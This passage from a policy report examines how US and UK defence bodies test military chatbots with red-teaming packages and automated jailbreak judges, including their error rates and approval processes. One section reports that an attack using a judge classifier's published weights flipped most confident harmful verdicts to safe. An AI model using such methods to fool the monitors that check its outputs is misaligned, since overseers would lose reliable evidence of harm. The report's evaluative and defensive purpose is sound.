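Measured error rates vary widely, and some are much higher than in this example. In *Insights and Current Gaps in Open-Source LLM Vulnerability Scanners*, Brokman, Hofman and colleagues (2024) compared four red-teaming tools, Giskard, NVIDIA's garak, Microsoft's PyRIT and Meta's CyberSecEval. They ran about 5,000 attack prompts against four language models and labelled more than 1,000 of the replies by hand. All four tools made notable scoring errors, and garak was the worst, with an error rate of 37 per cent in detecting successful attacks.

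The tested version of garak mostly looked for particular words or patterns in a reply. This method is fast and repeatable, but it can count an unusually worded refusal as compliance. PyRIT and Giskard, which used language models to score replies, were more reliable.

Garak also had the widest variety of attacks and the highest success rates. However, the team at Fujitsu Research that ran the study measured each tool's success rate with the tool's own scorer, so some of garak's apparent strength could be scoring error. It may well still be sensible to use garak for its attacks and another tool for scoring. The study tested versions from the second half of 2024, so it is not a sound basis for choosing between today's releases.

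*How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) tests the scorers alone, on 596 human-labelled replies from HarmBench, a public benchmark of harmful requests. A classifier trained for the task had a recall of 0.974 and a precision of 0.835, so it missed very little but raised too many false alarms. Three general language models, prompted to act as judges, had precision between 0.81 and 0.94 but recall between 0.06 and 0.65.

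Given 40 harmful replies, a judge at the bottom of that range would catch two or three, and one at the top would catch 26. Two teams using different judges could run the same attacks on the same chatbot and publish success rates that differ by a factor of ten. The first office's scoring model, with a recall of about 0.3, would have been fairly typical of these judges.

This finding does not necessarily contradict Brokman and colleagues, who found language-model scorers more reliable than pattern matching. A "language-model scorer" can be any model with any instructions, and the two studies used different ones. The safest conclusion is that a team can infer very little about a scorer's reliability from its type and has to measure the one it plans to use.

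Scorers can also be deliberately fooled. *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* describes attacks meant to make the trained classifier pass harmful replies as safe. Superficial changes to the replies worked at most 6.7 per cent of the time. An attack that used the classifier's published weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, reversed 21 of 30 confident and correct verdicts (70 per cent). The sample is small, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54 to 86 per cent. Two people checked 80 of the replies whose verdicts had changed and found that all were still harmful.

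### What carries over to military data

Automated scorers make errors in both directions, and the choice of scorer can change a result more than the choice of chatbot. This general finding also applies to repair manuals, because nothing about them would make a general-purpose judge more consistent.

Error rates measured on a benchmark do not carry over to the tool's use elsewhere, because precision depends on how common harmful replies are. The scoring model in the example has a precision of 40 per cent when 4 per cent of attacks succeed. Its precision would be 94 per cent on a benchmark where half the replies are harmful, even with the same recall and false-alarm rate. A vendor could honestly quote the 94 per cent, although most of the alarms in the ship-repair office would be false.

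Recall may not carry over either. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) argues that language-model judges become less reliable when the attacks, the model under test or the data differ from those they were checked on. A military repair chatbot differs in its data and probably in its model. The paper also describes earlier findings that judges give too much weight to style, such as politeness and completeness. A judge with this bias could pass a repair procedure that is polite and complete but wrong, which is the failure the chatbot team fears.

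What counts as harmful also changes. Public benchmarks mostly contain obviously dangerous requests, such as a request for malware. In a workshop, a dangerous reply might give the wrong torque for a bolt, an error that a general-purpose scorer cannot recognise. A scorer trained on civilian data may also flag a correct answer about removing the explosive charge from an ejection seat. Scorers will therefore probably miss more harmful replies and raise more false alarms on military material, though no public study seems to have measured this.

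Rankings of tools are the results least likely to hold in a new setting. The tool that scores best on public data might be the worst on ship-repair manuals, and a test on 200 local replies that mechanics have labelled would be more informative than any published table. The guidebook similarly warns that, in AI testing generally, models can be so sensitive to small changes in input that testers cannot safely generalise from particular tests.

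### What the Department builds for itself

JATIC, CDAO's collection of test software, is the Department's main attempt to supply its own tools. It began with a call to industry on 21 November 2022 for software to test image models. Bennet (2022), in *DoD Office Launches Software Prototype Challenge for AI Test and Evaluation*, lists language processing as outside the scope of that call, though the program hoped to address it. The chatbot team will therefore find little in JATIC for scoring replies.

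Several of the libraries for image models deal directly with the quality of evidence. CDAO's *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024) says that RealLabel uses a model's predictions to find images that people may have labelled wrongly, and that Terminus divides a dataset into training and test portions without skewing the mix of subgroups. Both come from MORSE Corp. Label errors make close scores hard to compare. If 3 per cent of the labels in a test set are wrong, a perfect model would score 97 per cent, and a tester could not tell whether a model that scored 96 was better or worse than one that scored 97.

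The Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) supplied one library of shared formats that let the tools work together and another that alters images to test robustness. IBM extended its Adversarial Robustness Toolbox into HEART, a version that emphasises defence uses such as drones and surveillance, according to *Adversarial AI Testing & Evaluation*. CDAO recommends the Python libraries for organisations that already have a machine-learning platform, and offers a separate platform, RAVEN, to those that do not.

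Government-funded tools can still give wrong answers. The Natural Robustness Toolkit, for example, relies on simulation, and the guidebook warns that a simulation accredited for traditional software needs more testing before it is used with a machine-learning model, because such models react to features of the data that don't affect people or older software. A simulated image may look foggy to an analyst but contain a pattern that real fog doesn't produce, and that pattern may make the model fail. MITRE's *Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC) Test and Evaluation Tools* describes a project to use or evaluate the collection, which is the kind of outside check that would help.

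The tools also need steady funding. Kitware reported that its second-phase award to maintain and develop its two toolkits was $2.2 million for one year. CDAO still lists JATIC as a resource on its undated *Testing and Evaluation* page.

The guidebook avoids such problems because it is only advice, and much of it is good. It advises testers to ask which errors matter to the system's users, because common summary scores give precision and recall equal weight, which is right for few missions. It also warns that the wrong metric can do more harm than no metric. However, it leaves generative AI to later editions, so a team testing a chatbot has to adapt advice that the Department wrote mostly for classifiers and prediction models.

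### The evaluation harness it wants to buy

In March 2026 the Defense Innovation Unit, which brings commercial technology into the Department, joined the Office of the Director of National Intelligence in asking companies for a system to fill this gap. *Pentagon seeks system to ensure AI models work as planned* (Peck, 2026) describes a "harness" into which testers could plug any company's AI and get a consistent evaluation. It would run attack prompts automatically and simulate stress and failing networks. It would also compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two together, because a model that does well by itself may still make its users worse at their jobs.

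The same call, for a project named Mystic Depot, asked for ways to build benchmarks for unclassified, secret and top secret work. According to ExecutiveGov's *DOW, ODNI Seek AI Evaluation Harness, Benchmark Proposals*, the benchmarks should be valid, reliable, resistant to gaming and able to distinguish levels of performance. Companies had until 24 March to respond.

The unit also wanted the tool to give no vendor a systematic advantage. Using the same prompts and scoring software for every vendor would not ensure this, as the example of the two equally safe chatbots with different reported rates shows. The supplier would also have to show that the scorer makes errors about equally often on each vendor's replies, and repeat the check when a vendor releases a new model.

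Five months later, the Department still lacked such a system, according to War on the Rocks' *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (2026). The article describes a "rent-a-bench" approach, in which the Department relies on benchmarks from the companies whose models it is buying. A June presidential memorandum ordered standardised testing methods and a reserve corps of outside technical experts. War on the Rocks calls these the right priorities, but neither will be put in place until Congress pays for it.

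### What the 2026 defence authorization act requires

U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533 ("Artificial intelligence model assessment and oversight")* (2025) requires a team from across the Department, led by the head of CDAO, to write a standard framework for assessing AI models. The framework must include performance standards, test procedures, documentation requirements and set periods for validating a model. It must also let the Department use assessments from other federal agencies.

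| Deadline | What the Department must have done |
|---|---|
| 1 June 2026 | Set up the team |
| 1 January 2027 | Named lead organisations for different uses of AI |
| 1 June 2027 | Finished the framework |
| 1 January 2028 | Assessed all major AI systems |

Only the first deadline has passed, and the Department does not appear to have announced whether it met it. The lack of an announcement is weak evidence that it missed the deadline, because the act requires a briefing to the congressional defence committees within 30 days of each step but no public notice. The later dates look hard to meet for an office whose Responsible AI Division is so short of staff.

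The act has no specific provisions for test tools. A system that the Department uses only for testing, and has not deployed for operations, does not count as a major AI system, so nobody has to assess the red-teaming package under this section. The chatbot might not count either, because a major system must have at least 500 users a year and affect an information system whose compromise would do serious harm. A chatbot for 300 mechanics would not qualify, no matter how dangerous its advice was.

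Still, the framework would be the obvious place to deal with scoring errors. The team has to set test procedures anyway, and could require anyone who reports an automated success rate to also report the scorer's precision and recall on a hand-checked sample from the same test. Meeting this requirement would take each program a day or two, and would have exposed the error in the first office's 4 per cent figure.

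Congress may also soon push for faster deployment. The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* contains a subcommittee's May 2026 proposal for a framework to deploy AI models on the Department's shared platforms within 30 days of their public release. The proposal requires compliance with existing testing rules, but section 1533 is not among the earlier laws it lists as ones the framework must fit with. If this text became law, CDAO would be responsible for one framework for assessing models and another for deploying them quickly, with no explicit duty to connect the two.

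### Public tests and closed tests

Outsiders can check a public test for errors, which makes it easier to trust. Brokman and colleagues could measure garak's errors because anyone may download and run it. But publishing the prompts also makes the results harder to trust, because a company can train its model on them. This can happen by accident if the prompts are on a website that the company collects for training data.

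Closed tests avoid most of this, which is presumably why the Defense Innovation Unit asked for resistance to gaming. But fewer people can check a closed test, so a wrong label could go unnoticed for years, and a company that fails has no good way to show that the test was at fault.

The Department can still keep its prompts private when it uses a public package that outsiders have examined. JATIC already allows this, because its libraries are open source and a program can use them with its own images.

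The hardest decision is whether to publish the scoring model. Publishing its weights lets others measure its errors, but also enables the kind of attack that reversed 21 of 30 verdicts. In that attack, a researcher constructed the replies one by one. Training a chatbot to produce such replies would be harder for a company, so the danger is less immediate than that result might make it seem. A reasonable compromise is to use a published scorer during development, and people or an unpublished scorer for the test used to decide whether to field the system.

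A team can also use a private set of prompts to check whether a public set still gives reliable results. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 public prompts (1 per cent) succeed against a new chatbot, compared with 12 of 200 fresh private prompts (6 per cent), and that people have checked every reply. The company may have trained the chatbot on the public prompts, or the private ones may simply be harder to resist. To find out which, the team can run both sets on an older model that predates the public prompts. If 5 per cent of the public prompts and 6 per cent of the private ones succeed against that model, the two sets are about equally hard to resist, and training on the public set is the likely explanation for the new chatbot's results.

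Closed prompts also become less useful each time a team sends them to a model on a company's servers, because the company receives a copy. The mechanics' chatbot runs inside the Department's cloud with its outgoing connections blocked, so the restrictions that protect the manuals also protect the prompts. Elsewhere, a team should assume that it can use a closed set only a few times. It could publish each batch after retiring it so that outsiders can check the labels, but any prompts that quote controlled manuals would have to stay closed.

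## How Britain, other allies and NATO decide

Suppose a British unit has its own repair chatbot and wants to test it with the same red-teaming package. In 2023 the Ministry of Defence (the Ministry) stopped giving new projects the nearest British equivalent of an authorization to operate. The team will instead follow one policy on AI and another on cyber security, and people inside the project will make most of the decisions.

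### Whether the AI policy covers test tools

Britain's main policy on military AI is the Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually known as JSP 936. It applies to all defence projects that include AI and separates what staff must do from what they should do. The cover note calls much of it an "ideal end state", because many of the supporting tools and frameworks were unfinished in November 2024. A team that cannot yet comply has to understand the risk and plan how it will comply. The Ministry promised to review the policy at least every two years, so a team should check for a newer version.

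JSP 936 describes AI as machines that perform tasks normally requiring human intelligence. Its scope depends largely on whether an item was developed or bought for a specific defence need. It covers object detection for surveillance and language models for human resources work. Public search engines, predictive text on phones and low-risk uses of office software are out of scope, and none of the examples is a test tool.

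The red-teaming package's ordinary Python code is not AI under this description, but the scoring model fits the description well because it does a human reader's job. The model is almost certainly in scope if the team trained it on repair manuals. It is less clear whether a general-purpose model the team downloaded for one test counts as acquired for a defence need.

If the scoring model is in scope, three Ministry of Defence rules would help with the kind of scoring error that turned 14 per cent into 4. Documents produced with AI must disclose its use, so the test report would have to state that a model scored the replies. An expert should check AI output that supports an important or risky decision, so here a mechanic should read a sample. Where AI replaces people, the team must consider whether the existing performance targets still apply. If an experienced mechanic misses one harmful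 reply in ten, a scoring model that misses seven in ten would be very hard to justify.

The chatbot is in scope even if the scoring model is not, and the rules for the chatbot project cover the tools that test it. The project's plans should include any tools that produce assurance evidence, and planning typically aims to define those tools and how the team will gain confidence in their performance. This guidance is closer to what a red-teaming package needs than the evidence list in the US software instruction, which leaves out a scorer's errors. However, the Ministry uses only the word "should" and does not specify how much checking is enough.

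The rule on test data is stricter. Teams must document the provenance of all data used to train or test an AI system, including data from third parties. The package's 1,000 attack prompts are test data, so the British team has to find out and record who wrote them.

JSP 936 also requires risk owners to decide whether the evidence is adequate. The more they rely on the system, the more confidence they need. Aviation engineers qualify their tools on much the same principle, but American authorizing officials have no duty to judge evidence this way. A British risk owner could still accept a wrong success rate, but it would be clear who had accepted it.

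### Who approves an AI project

Every use of AI needs an ethical risk rating that combines the severity and likelihood of harm. The rating determines who must approve the project. A critical risk goes to the second permanent under secretary, one of the Ministry's most senior officials, or, in exceptional cases, to ministers. A major risk goes to a body that oversees the whole of defence, such as its investment approvals committee. Moderate and minor risks are approved within the service or agency that runs the project.

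The Ministry of Defence bases the level of approval on residual risk, meaning the risk that remains when the safeguards are in place and working as intended. A faulty test tool can therefore change who makes the decision. If the chatbot team argues that its safeguards stop nearly all attacks, and cites an attack success rate of 4 per cent when the true rate is 14 per cent, the risk may be rated too low and the project may go to a less senior approver than it should. Part 1 of JSP 936, which contains the directives, sets no numerical thresholds, so it is unclear whether an error of this size would be enough to change the approver.

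Each of the Ministry's main organisations must also appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer to make sure it has the processes, training and escalation routes needed to follow the policy. Every year, each organisation's board sends the second permanent under secretary a statement of AI ethical assurance, with evidence an auditor could check.

Seventeen organisations, from the Army to the UK Hydrographic Office, had nominated an officer by October 2025, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025). The officers do not develop, test or certify AI systems, so a tester cannot ask one to certify the red-teaming package, and a vendor's claim to have such a certificate would be wrong.

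The posts have been filled, but the Ministry of Defence says its work on responsible AI is at a "formative stage". All the organisations named the shortage of qualified people as the main problem in their statements. In some organisations, technical experts support the officer on top of their normal jobs. A minority said they were not yet using AI.

The Ministry compiled this summary from its organisations' reports about themselves. It does not include the number of projects at each risk level, or the number that an officer stopped or changed. Although it is good evidence that the roles exist, it is weak evidence that they work. GAO's outside audit of the US Department is much clearer.

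### When the AI comes from outside

The Ministry must have the same level of confidence in AI it acquires externally as in AI developed in-house. Defence minister Luke Pollard repeated this requirement in a written answer in October 2025, published in Parallel Parliament's *Defence* (2025). He added that the Ministry would use Britain's market of independent assurance firms.

The rule works best when there is a contract. The team must then require the supplier to show that it is competent, and a supplier that builds on open-source tools must argue convincingly that the tools have not undermined confidence in the finished AI. The Ministry of Defence accepts that open-source software is hard to assure to the same degree as software written to order. The red-teaming package's four volunteer maintainers have no contract, so the British team would have to produce the evidence itself.

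A British technology minister told Parliament in March 2026 that the government's digital department requires full consideration of open-source software, according to Parallel Parliament's *Government Departments* (2026). The minister's answer concerned the oversight of major IT spending, so the requirement has little direct effect on a free package.

The scoring model is harder to fit into the rules. Before a team reuses an existing model, the risk owner must have enough information about its assumptions, known errors and weaknesses to understand the risk. If the rules also apply to the scoring model's own training data, the team must document where that data came from. The team often can't do this for a small model from a public website, because the developers kept the data secret. JSP 936 lets a team adapt a requirement it cannot meet if it assesses and manages the extra risk. For the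 scoring model, this could mean blocking its network access and checking more of its verdicts by hand.

The Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for AI, proposed a way to organise this sort of evidence ten months before JSP 936 appeared. *AI Assurance for UK National Security* (Powell and Oswald, 2024) sets out a framework for AI, including open-source systems, that an outside party has at least partly designed, developed or deployed. The supplier and the customer first fill in a system card, a structured document covering the law, the supply chain, performance, security and ethics. Reviewers on the customer's side then decide whether the evidence justifies deployment. The template is in the full study, CETaS's *Assurance of Third-Party AI Systems for UK National Security* (2024).

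A system card for the scoring model would have an obvious gap in the section on training data. That gap is useful because a reviewer who sees it has to decide whether to accept it. Powell and Oswald also recommended contract clauses giving customers the right to audit and spot-check suppliers, though these would not bind a volunteer.

The framework is a proposal for national security bodies to try out, and it does not bind the Ministry. It warns that assurance can easily become a "rubber-stamping exercise" if reviewers lack skill or diligence. The senior officers' report suggests that this is still a real danger, because the people who would do the reviewing are in short supply.

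### Who accepts the security risk

Under the old British system, a project sought security accreditation from a specialist called an accreditor. Projects often added security at the end, according to *Secure by Design* (2023), a post by Defence Digital, the Ministry of Defence's technology organisation. The Ministry launched a replacement, also called Secure by Design, on 28 July 2023 and stopped accrediting new projects, as its *CyDR Defence Industry Cyber Security Assurance and Risk Balance Case processes* explains. Accredited systems could keep their accreditation until it expired.

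Under the Ministry of Defence's *Secure by Design Requirements* (2023), the senior responsible owner is accountable for a project's cyber security throughout its life. The owner decides how much cyber risk the project may carry, within limits the Ministry sets. The delivery team keeps a register of the risks, with an accountable person for each, and reviews it at least every quarter. Before the system handles Ministry data or goes live, the team must show that it has reduced the risks to the agreed level.

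The former accreditors became cyber security assessors. The team has to satisfy both the owner and an assessor, who checks independently whether the team has followed the rules.

The Ministry of Defence's *Industry Security Notice (ISN)* (2010), a list of current notices last updated on 2 December 2026, no longer includes the 2023 requirements. But the division of responsibility seems to have survived. Logiq's *MOD Secure by Design* (2026), a guide to the official guidance as of June, explains that the owner accepts the cyber risk and stays accountable for it even when an independent assessor has examined the project. Logiq is a consultancy that helped the Ministry introduce the approach and sells advice on it.

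Delivery teams track their security work in an official tool, which can produce a Statement of Assurance once the owner is satisfied. The statement records what one owner accepted for one system, though a vendor could easily present it as more. Logiq stresses that it is neither an accreditation nor a security certificate.

For the red-teaming package, the British team would add it to the test environment's risk register, run much the same security tests as the American team, and show the results to the assessor and the owner. The 2023 requirements have no separate route for components, unlike the American process with its Assess Only option. Teams must reassess the risks whenever a system's functions, vulnerabilities or threats change, which would cover both adding the package and later changing the scoring model.

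Giving this decision to the project's own leader has two advantages. The leader knows what the mission loses through delay and can weigh that against the security risk. The team also does not have to search for an official willing to take on its system.

The disadvantage is that someone with a deadline has a reason to accept too much risk. The owner may also not recognise a bad risk, because the role does not require a qualification in cyber security, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Secure by Design (SbD) resources workshop*, whereas an American authorizing official must have expertise in the technology. The Ministry's *Secure by Design problem book* lists unsolved problems, the first of which is how to train people for work that the policy assumes they are already qualified to do.

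A good assessor can make up for much of this by explaining the risk clearly. But the 2023 requirements do not specify whether the assessor can stop the system from going live if the owner disagrees. The British arrangement therefore depends more than the American one on the judgement of a single person in the project.

That person cannot approve an exception to standard policy alone. According to the Ministry of Defence, an exception requires a Risk Balance Case, which an assessor reviews before the Ministry's Senior Information Risk Owner or a delegate decides. The owner would need one, for example, to use the original version of the package if sending every reply to a commercial company's servers broke the Ministry's rules on handling information. However, the Ministry's list of notices shows that Secure by Design has replaced an earlier version of this process, so a team should ask which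 procedure now applies.

### What a result in the AI Model Arena is worth

The Ministry does not publish a list of AI systems that comply with JSP 936. It argues that compliance depends on how a system does something rather than what it does, so the same idea may comply or not depending on choices made during development. This also applies to test tools, since the red-teaming package had a different problem with each scoring model.

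The Ministry does compare products, though. The Defence AI Centre, which promotes AI across the armed forces, opened its AI Model Arena in March 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence*. Companies enter their models, and the Arena can assess up to 100 at once for performance, reliability, robustness and security on military tasks. The centre developed it with the British AI company Advai and a government investment fund, according to the Ministry of Defence's *Launching the AI Model Arena*.

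Suppliers can gain time with military users and a chance to develop their models further, as a Ministry of Defence competition that began in September 2026 shows. In *DDAITF/008 Computer Vision Capability*, the Ministry sought models that can detect military objects from drones flying in a swarm. In the first stage, which ran until 11 October, companies competed on how well their models performed, not on written proposals. Those that progressed then had about two weeks to work with military users on more realistic data. The Ministry planned a third stage for early 2027, in which the selected companies would continue to develop their models.

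A good result in the first stage therefore brings feedback and possibly a place in the second, but not permission to run the model on a defence system. The Ministry of Defence describes the Arena as a way to sort suppliers before the more comprehensive testing that precedes deployment. It also predicts that the Arena will eventually provide the same insight as more intensive reviews in much less time, but the announcement offers no evidence for this.

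The Arena tests AI models, so it could not assess the red-teaming package. But the Arena is itself a collection of test tools, and suppliers have good reason to ask how often its results are wrong. Object detection is one of the easier tasks to score, because people can mark the correct answers on the images in advance. A competition for chatbots would be much harder to score fairly.

Suppliers can also follow the AI Practitioner's Handbook, which the Defence AI Centre published in 2026 separately from its better-known Defence AI Playbook. According to Whittaker's *AI and Defence*, a law firm's summary, the handbook turns JSP 936 into steps and templates. A model card records a model's purpose, performance and limits, and a system card does the same for the whole system around it. The handbook also sets out what evidence a project needs and when to refer a decision to someone more senior.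 Its material on law, ethics and governance was still unfinished when Whittaker wrote.

Completed templates make a supplier's evidence easier to review, but they do not count as approval. Suppliers do not have to appoint their own Responsible AI Senior Officer, although Whittaker expects many to have someone in a similar role.

Buyers will have less time to review this evidence than they used to. Since April 2026 the Ministry has sent software, AI and off-the-shelf purchases through a three-month fast lane, compared with a previous average of 6.5 years, according to CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era*. Checking a scoring model against a few hundred replies takes days, so it fits into three months, though finding qualified people to do it may take longer.

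### NATO and other allies

In November 2024, NATO's Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board was developing a certification standard for responsible AI, with Britain's support, according to the Ministry of Defence. The Ministry planned to use the outcome in later versions of JSP 936. It considers its ethical principles closely aligned with NATO's.

Shared principles give allies little help in judging a particular test. Two countries can agree that AI should be reliable and still disagree about whether a 4 per cent attack success rate, measured by a scoring model that nobody has checked, shows that a chatbot is reliable. A certification standard would help more if it specified what evidence a country must provide about its test tools. JSP 936 does not indicate whether the NATO standard would do so.

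The European Defence Agency, an EU body, has a catalogue more like CDAO's list. *Toolkits and Frameworks* covers tools for attacking AI systems, with separate headings for commercial and open-source ones, and describes products from companies such as Ansys and IABG. France and Germany belong to the agency, but Britain does not. A German tester could use the catalogue to find candidates, but the German authorities would presumably still decide whether to run one on a German military network.

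Britain has arrangements with Australia and Canada for handling and transmitting classified information, and the Ministry of Defence listed both as current in December 2026. They would matter if a British team wanted to send its log of successful attacks to an Australian team. Permission to send a classified log is separate from permission to run the software that produced it.

Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Japan, India and Singapore each decide what may run on their own defence networks, and British policy does not describe their rules. A team that wants to use the package on one of these networks should ask the network's owner who accepts the risk and what evidence that person needs.

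### Whether one ally's approval counts for another

When Britain receives AI from an ally, JSP 936 requires the British organisation's Responsible AI Senior Officer, acting through local delegates, to be satisfied that the AI and its data meet British policy. This includes providing a Statement of AI Ethics Assurance. An American authorization would not be enough, although the evidence behind it would help. The Ministry of Defence also applies British legal and ethical rules to any AI it uses abroad.

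The duty is weaker when Britain shares its own AI. The officer should then be satisfied, as far as possible, that the partner will use it in line with British policy.

Acceptance of the security risk does not transfer automatically between countries either. The US rule on accepting another office's evidence applies to the Department's own officials, so a British owner has no duty to follow it. An American official could consider a British Statement of Assurance as evidence, but would still have to make the American decision personally.

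In a joint operation, each country's responsibilities depend on whose system people use. Suppose American and British mechanics share a base. If the British mechanics log in to the American chatbot, the American authorizing official has already accepted the risk of running it, but the British side still has to be satisfied with the AI that its people rely on. If the British unit installs the red-teaming package on its own network, the British owner has to accept the risk. If the two networks exchange data, both sides have to assess the connection.

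The American team's file would still save a lot of work, because its evidence about the package itself is as useful to a British team as to another American office.

The British team should still compare the model's scores with human scores. British manuals may use different names for tools and give torque in newton metres instead of pound-feet. If a reply gave 50 pound-feet where the manual specifies 50 newton metres, a mechanic who followed it would overtighten the bolt by about 36 per cent. A scoring model that the Americans had checked only on their own manuals might pass that reply because the number is right.

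Sometimes the first team cannot share its file. Logiq reports that the Ministry cannot always share threat models and risk information with its own suppliers, and that export restrictions or commercial secrecy may prevent suppliers from sharing theirs. These obstacles are likely to be worse between countries. A team that expects to work with an ally could keep its evidence about the public package separate from everything about its own network and manuals, so that it can share the evidence about the package without waiting for permission to release the rest.

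The table compares only the United States and Britain because the British documents do not establish who makes these decisions for NATO and the other allies. NATO and those allies may still have published rules.

| Question | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|
| Who judges whether the tool is suitable? | The program manager | The delivery team, which should explain its choice of tools in the project's plans |
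| Who accepts the security risk? | The authorizing official | The project's senior responsible owner, after an independent assessor has checked the work |
| Who judges the test evidence? | The testers or managers who rely on it, or an accreditation authority where the rules on models and simulations apply | The owner of the risk that the evidence concerns |
| What is a catalogue entry worth? | It depends on the catalogue; an entry on CDAO's list is neither an endorsement nor an approval | The civil portfolio disclaims endorsement; a good Arena result can take a supplier to the next stage |
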